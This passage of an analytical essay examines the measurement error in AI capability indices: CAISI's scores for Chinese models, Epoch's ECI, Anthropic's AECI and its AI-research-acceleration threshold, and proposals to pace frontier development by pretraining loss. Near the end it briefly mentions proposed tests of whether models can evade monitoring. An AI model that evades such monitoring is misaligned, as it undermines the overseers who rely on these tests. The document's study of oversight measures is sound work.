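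Psychometrics cannot determine how much worse a miss is than a needless restriction, and disagreement about this matters as much as measurement error. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the working cutoff would be 2.33 standard errors below the original. Raising that ratio from 9 to 99 therefore lowers the cutoff almost as much as doubling the standard error would.

Manufacturers have a similar problem when a part's measured size is close to the permitted limit. Shakarji and Phillips, in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules*, explain that decision rules define how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting a product. A rule for language models could require at least 90% confidence that a model is below the cutoff before anyone clears it. Agreeing on the rule before testing would prevent a developer or regulator from interpreting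 a borderline result in whichever way suits them.

### General ability and dangerous skills

All of these calculations assume that the decision is about general ability. Often the real concern is one dangerous skill, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Models with high general ability tend to be better at such things, but the relationship is imperfect. If the skill has a standard deviation of 1 and its correlation with general ability is r, then predicting the skill from a general score leaves

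standard error for the skill = √(1 − ρ × r²)

The table assumes a correlation of 0.8.

| Evidence | Standard error for the skill |
|---|---|
| General score with a reliability of 0.79 | 0.70 |
| General score with a reliability of 0.96 | 0.62 |
| General ability known exactly | 0.60 |
| Direct test of the skill with a reliability of 0.79 | 0.46 |

Removing all the error from the general score reduces the uncertainty about the skill only from 0.70 to 0.60. A direct test leaves less uncertainty than that if its reliability is above 0.64, the square of 0.8. Nunnally and Bernstein warn in their 1994 edition, as quoted by Lance and colleagues, to "never switch to a less valid measure simply because it is more reliable".

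Suppose an evaluator knows that a model's general ability is exactly 0.5, and the skill becomes dangerous at one standard deviation above average. The model's expected skill is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, which is one standard error below the dangerous level. The model therefore has a 16% chance of being dangerous, and a more precise general score cannot lower that figure.

The correlation might also not apply to the model under review. Stanford AIMS Lab's statistical model has a separate term for language models that do unusually well or badly on particular questions given their overall ability. A developer could cause this deliberately by training a model intensively on security tasks or removing most biology texts from its training data. A correlation calculated from ordinary models would then give the wrong prediction for that model.

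General scores are more useful for ruling out danger in weak models. If a model's general ability is exactly one standard deviation below average, its expected skill is −0.8. That is three standard errors below the dangerous level, so the model's chance of being dangerous is about 0.1%. Before relying on that figure, an evaluator would need to know that nobody had trained the model specifically for the skill.

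## Capability indices already used by governments and developers

General-capability scores already support public claims about AI. A US government office uses one to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones, and Anthropic uses another to check whether its own progress has sped up. Both scores come from applying item response theory to results from many benchmarks, and both have error bars, so readers can partly check how well they support these claims.

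### CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available Chinese model. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI fitted the Rasch model to results from 35 language models on 16 benchmarks to estimate a single ability score for each language model. It gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. The score therefore measures success across five domains that CAISI chose. It is not a factor score, because correlations between benchmarks do not affect the weights.

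CAISI reports ability on an Elo scale, named after the chess rating system. A gain of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, and a gain of 400 points raises them tenfold, so one logit is about 174 points. The ± in CAISI's table marks a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 1232 to 1288 | 14 |
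| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 972 to 1026 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 772 to 828 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 703 to 795 | 23 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If the errors are independent, the 95% margin for the difference is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, so the gap is more than eleven times the margin.

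DeepSeek V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points. The margin of error for that difference is √(28² + 46²), or 54, so the lead falls just short of the usual standard for a clear difference. DeepSeek V4 is still probably the stronger model, because it equals or beats GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks for which CAISI lists both. GPT-5.4 mini has no result for abstract reasoning, which may explain its wider interval.

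### Benchmark choice and CAISI's intervals

CAISI does not explain how it calculated the intervals, but comparing their width with the interval that question sampling alone would produce offers a clue. The formula for test information gives that interval. DeepSeek V4 solved 74% of the 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and an estimated 32% of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. If the questions within each set were equally hard, the two sets would supply 94 + 62 = 156 units of information, giving a standard error of 0.08 logits and a 95% interval of ±27 points.

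This check is rough because it leaves out the other benchmarks, which would narrow the interval, and differences in difficulty within each set, which would widen it. Even so, luck on individual questions could account for most or all of the published ±28, leaving little or none of it to cover error from the choice of benchmarks.

The choice of benchmarks greatly affects how capable DeepSeek V4 appears. V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out about two months before it, on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report. It performs like GPT-5, which came out about eight months before it, on CAISI's suite. The eight-month figure deserves more trust because developers have a reason to pick flattering benchmarks, and CAISI committed to its suite before seeing the results. Even a neutral evaluator, however, would have to choose among many reasonable suites.

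CAISI's own results give a rough idea of how much the gap could change with a different benchmark suite. The next table shows GPT-5.5's average accuracies minus DeepSeek V4's, after converting both to logits.

| Domain | GPT-5.5's lead (logits) |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.65 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1.49 |
| Software engineering | 0.96 |
| Natural sciences | 0.63 |

(Mathematics is missing because GPT-5.5 solved every problem in one of the three sets, and 100% has no finite logit.)

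These leads average 1.18 logits, which is less than the 460-point gap implies, partly because mixing easy and hard questions compresses differences in accuracy. If the four domains were a random sample of all the domains CAISI might have tested, the average would have a standard error of 0.24 logits, or 20%. That is about 90 points of the 460-point gap, compared with 20 points from the published intervals. Four domains are too few for a firm estimate, but these figures suggest that the published intervals greatly understate the uncertainty in claims about general capability. GPT-5.5's lead would remain clear even with the larger error, but DeepSeek V4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is much less secure.

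### From points to months

CAISI gives no uncertainty interval for the eight-month lag. In its chart, CAISI fits straight lines to the scores of leading US and Chinese models by release date, so the lag depends on the height and slope of those lines as well as on DeepSeek V4's score.

If GPT-5.5 lies on the US line, the line rises about 58 points a month (460 points in eight months). The published error in DeepSeek V4's score, ±28 points, then amounts to only half a month. A standard error of 90 points would give a 95% range of about three months either way, or a lag of 5 to 11 months. Error in the fitted lines would widen the range.

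If CAISI's benchmarks exaggerated every difference in ability by a fifth, the gap and the monthly rise would both be a fifth too large, so the errors would cancel and the lag in months would stay the same. Errors from benchmarks on which Chinese models do unusually badly would not cancel in this way.

### The GLM-5.2 report

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same Rasch model to assess another openly available Chinese model. It again included 35 language models but used 15 benchmarks, and it made three changes that affect precision.

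CAISI now shows a 95% confidence band around each trend line. The band covers the whole line at once, so CAISI can reject a straight trend that leaves the band at even one date. A reader can draw a horizontal line at a model's score, and the dates where it enters and leaves the US band give a range for the model's lag. This range accounts for uncertainty in the trend, but not in the model's score or the choice of benchmarks.

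CAISI also fitted a separate statistical model to the cybersecurity benchmarks. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. Its overall capability resembled that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025, but in cybersecurity it was closer to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which put it only about four months behind. The cybersecurity score is more relevant to decisions about hacking risk.

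The report names these matching models instead of stating a lag in months. That avoids some false precision, but a claim that models are similar also needs an uncertainty interval, because many models will appear similar on an imprecise test.

The meaning of ± also changed. In the May table of abilities it was a 95% interval, but in the GLM-5.2 report it is one standard error. That report lists a result of 39.3 ± 2.9% on the 285 hacking challenges, and the standard error for that score is √(0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 285), or 2.9%. Anyone who read the later figures as 95% intervals would underestimate their uncertainty by about half.

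Neither meaning covers how CAISI ran the tests. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On a test where a model scores 97.8%, a drop of seven percentage points corresponds to about 260 Elo points. Combining several benchmarks reduces the effect, but it is still far larger than the sampling error.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

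Developers and researchers more often use Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a scale for comparing models over time.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method used by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a common scale, without assuming how training compute relates to performance.

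The index includes intervals for its scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval extends 4.4 points above the score but only 2.5 below it, as one would expect if few benchmarks are hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's score.

Epoch AI uses the index mainly to study trends. It found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with growth speeding up in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then fitted several curves to each of four capability metrics and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four metrics gave strong evidence of acceleration. This kind of conclusion can hold even if any one model's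 score is considerably wrong, because many models contribute to the curve.

Comparing two models is harder. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the ECI that allows direct comparisons and gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The Bayesian method produces many plausible sets of scores, each covering all the models. An analyst can count how often one model outscores another across those sets, and any errors the two scores share cancel out.

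The new intervals still depend on the analyst's decisions. One is how to clip perfect scores, which means replacing them with slightly lower scores that have finite logits (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). Replacing 100% with 99% gives a logit of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. The choice affects the strongest models most because they have the most perfect scores.

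### Anthropic's index and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. The company reasoned that AI could not be causing such an acceleration if general capability were not growing faster. The index could therefore help rule out that the threshold had been crossed, but a faster trend would only call for further investigation.

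The AECI scale is based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic warns that few results connect its internal data to public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

To get error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that contained 95% of the results. Unlike CAISI's intervals, these respond directly to the choice of benchmarks. They are probably too narrow, though, because any two refits share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average of independent benchmarks,

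variance across refits = (share dropped ÷ share kept) × real sampling variance

The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter, so the error bars would be half as wide as they should be. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but the same problem applies unless Anthropic corrected for it, and the card describes no correction.

Anthropic calls the error bars for Mythos Preview "quite large", since most benchmarks were too easy for the model. It says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable set could raise or lower the model's score. Refitting on subsets of Anthropic's own benchmarks cannot show how the model would score on a set chosen by someone else.

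### A trend based on eight models

The 300 models help set the scale, but the trend uses only Anthropic models that were the company's best when released. Anthropic fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three recent models marked the break.

Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. In the second case, the later slope was based on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. A one-point error in the difference between their scores would change that slope by about six points a year, more than a third of the earlier slope.

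The earlier trend in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is based on eight models, ending with Opus 4.6. A line through them rises 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error bars, while Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

A 5.8-point departure from the trend line is surprising only if earlier models were close to the line. If the eight earlier models were evenly spaced in time, a ninth would have to miss the line by 3.1 times their typical scatter to stand out at the 95% level, so that scatter would have to be below 1.9 points. Anthropic describes the earlier trend as steady enough to reveal a meaningful departure, but readers can't check this without knowing the size of the scatter.

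Later scores are consistent with faster growth. Anthropic's unreleased internal models scored 175.8 in August and 186.3 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that the company published in December. The increase is equivalent to about 42 points a year. This estimate again depends on the errors in two scores and on the scale having stayed fixed.

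### Other evidence in Anthropic's judgement

The range of slope ratios includes 2, the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration, so the index could not show whether progress had accelerated that much. The policy concerns acceleration caused by AI, and even a precise ratio would not have identified the cause.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing the company's researchers. It interviewed the people behind the recent gains, who credited human research. Staff surveyed typically estimated that the model made people about four times as productive, which Anthropic calculated would less than double overall progress. Anthropic also followed up early claims of major AI contributions and found that the contributions were smaller than they had first seemed. It was less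 confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

METR, an outside reviewer, also treated the index as one piece of evidence among several. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the published case inadequate. That case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the lowest answer to the key question was a chance below 50%. METR counted the index results and other material that Anthropic shared privately as meaningful extra evidence, but it also needed its own tests and the model's public record to reach its conclusion.

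Readers cannot always see this other evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The proposal to pace AI development

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, which later trains it to solve problems and act as an assistant. It is a direct measurement of one model on one body of text, with no factor model or comparison group.

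Progress seems to have accelerated more sharply when measured by pretraining loss than by the capability indices. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, METR noted that the Epoch index had not accelerated as much.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) illustrates this with four OpenAI models.

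| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the AECI. That gap is unlikely to be measurement error if AECI intervals are about as wide as the seven-point interval that Epoch AI gives for Gemini 3 Pro.

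Kaplan also argues that developers could make loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, whereas to lower their score on a capability index they would have to sell a worse product or misreport results. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe.

Other commentators still see a use for loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it as one metric, but notes that developers are hard to compare because their models differ in training data and in how they divide text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that developers could game loss. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss but could be extremely capable. They still support a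 limit on pre-training perplexity as part of a wider agreement, with auditors to catch such tricks.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index such as Epoch AI's, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Decisions would therefore not depend on a general-capability score alone. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three other measures, none of which is a general-capability score: AI's share of research work, human oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute.

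An index would need to be more precise to set a limit than to describe a trend. In the December data, Claude Fable 5.2 is 3.0 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap is well within the error a single score might have, and the two scores are not directly comparable because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

A limit set in index points also depends on the spacing between models, which can change even when their order does not. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 4,605 benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality. Excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it changed the estimated annual price trend by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73 log-point fall. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence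 that a limit or growth rate is stable.

### Legal thresholds

Most legal thresholds still rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Training compute avoids the errors of benchmark scores but is only a proxy for ability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

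The EU's AI Act comes closer to measuring capability directly. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so in practice the classification depends heavily on training compute. The European Commission can also designate a model after considering several criteria, including benchmark results, the number of parameters and the number of users. The Act sets no cutoff on a factor score or on any of the indices described here.

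If regulators used an index to apply the Act's definition, they would be comparing a model with the current leaders, where the gaps between scores are small relative to their errors. The standard would also rise whenever a stronger model appeared. Regulators would need to decide which models count as the most advanced and how confident they must be that a new model matches them.

### What publishers would need to report

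CAISI could answer most of the open questions with data it already has. If it published all 35 scores, readers could calculate their reliability and see how close together the leading models are. Refitting the statistical model without each benchmark in turn would show how much the scores depend on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic's internal benchmarks must stay private to remain useful, but an outside evaluator could run the same check on them and publish only the results.

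| Publisher | What it reports | What readers still need |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 95% intervals, numbers of models and benchmarks, a band around the trend | How it calculates the intervals, all 35 scores, results without each benchmark, an interval for any lag in months |
| Epoch AI | Intervals, direct comparisons of models | How far scores change with the treatment of perfect results and the choice of benchmarks |
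| Anthropic | Refitting method, range of slope ratios | Error bars as numbers, corrected for overlap between refits; scatter around the trend; an outside check of the private benchmarks |
| Anyone setting a limit | No index-based limit exists yet | A fixed set of reference benchmarks, the standard error near the limit, the confidence required before a model counts as below it |
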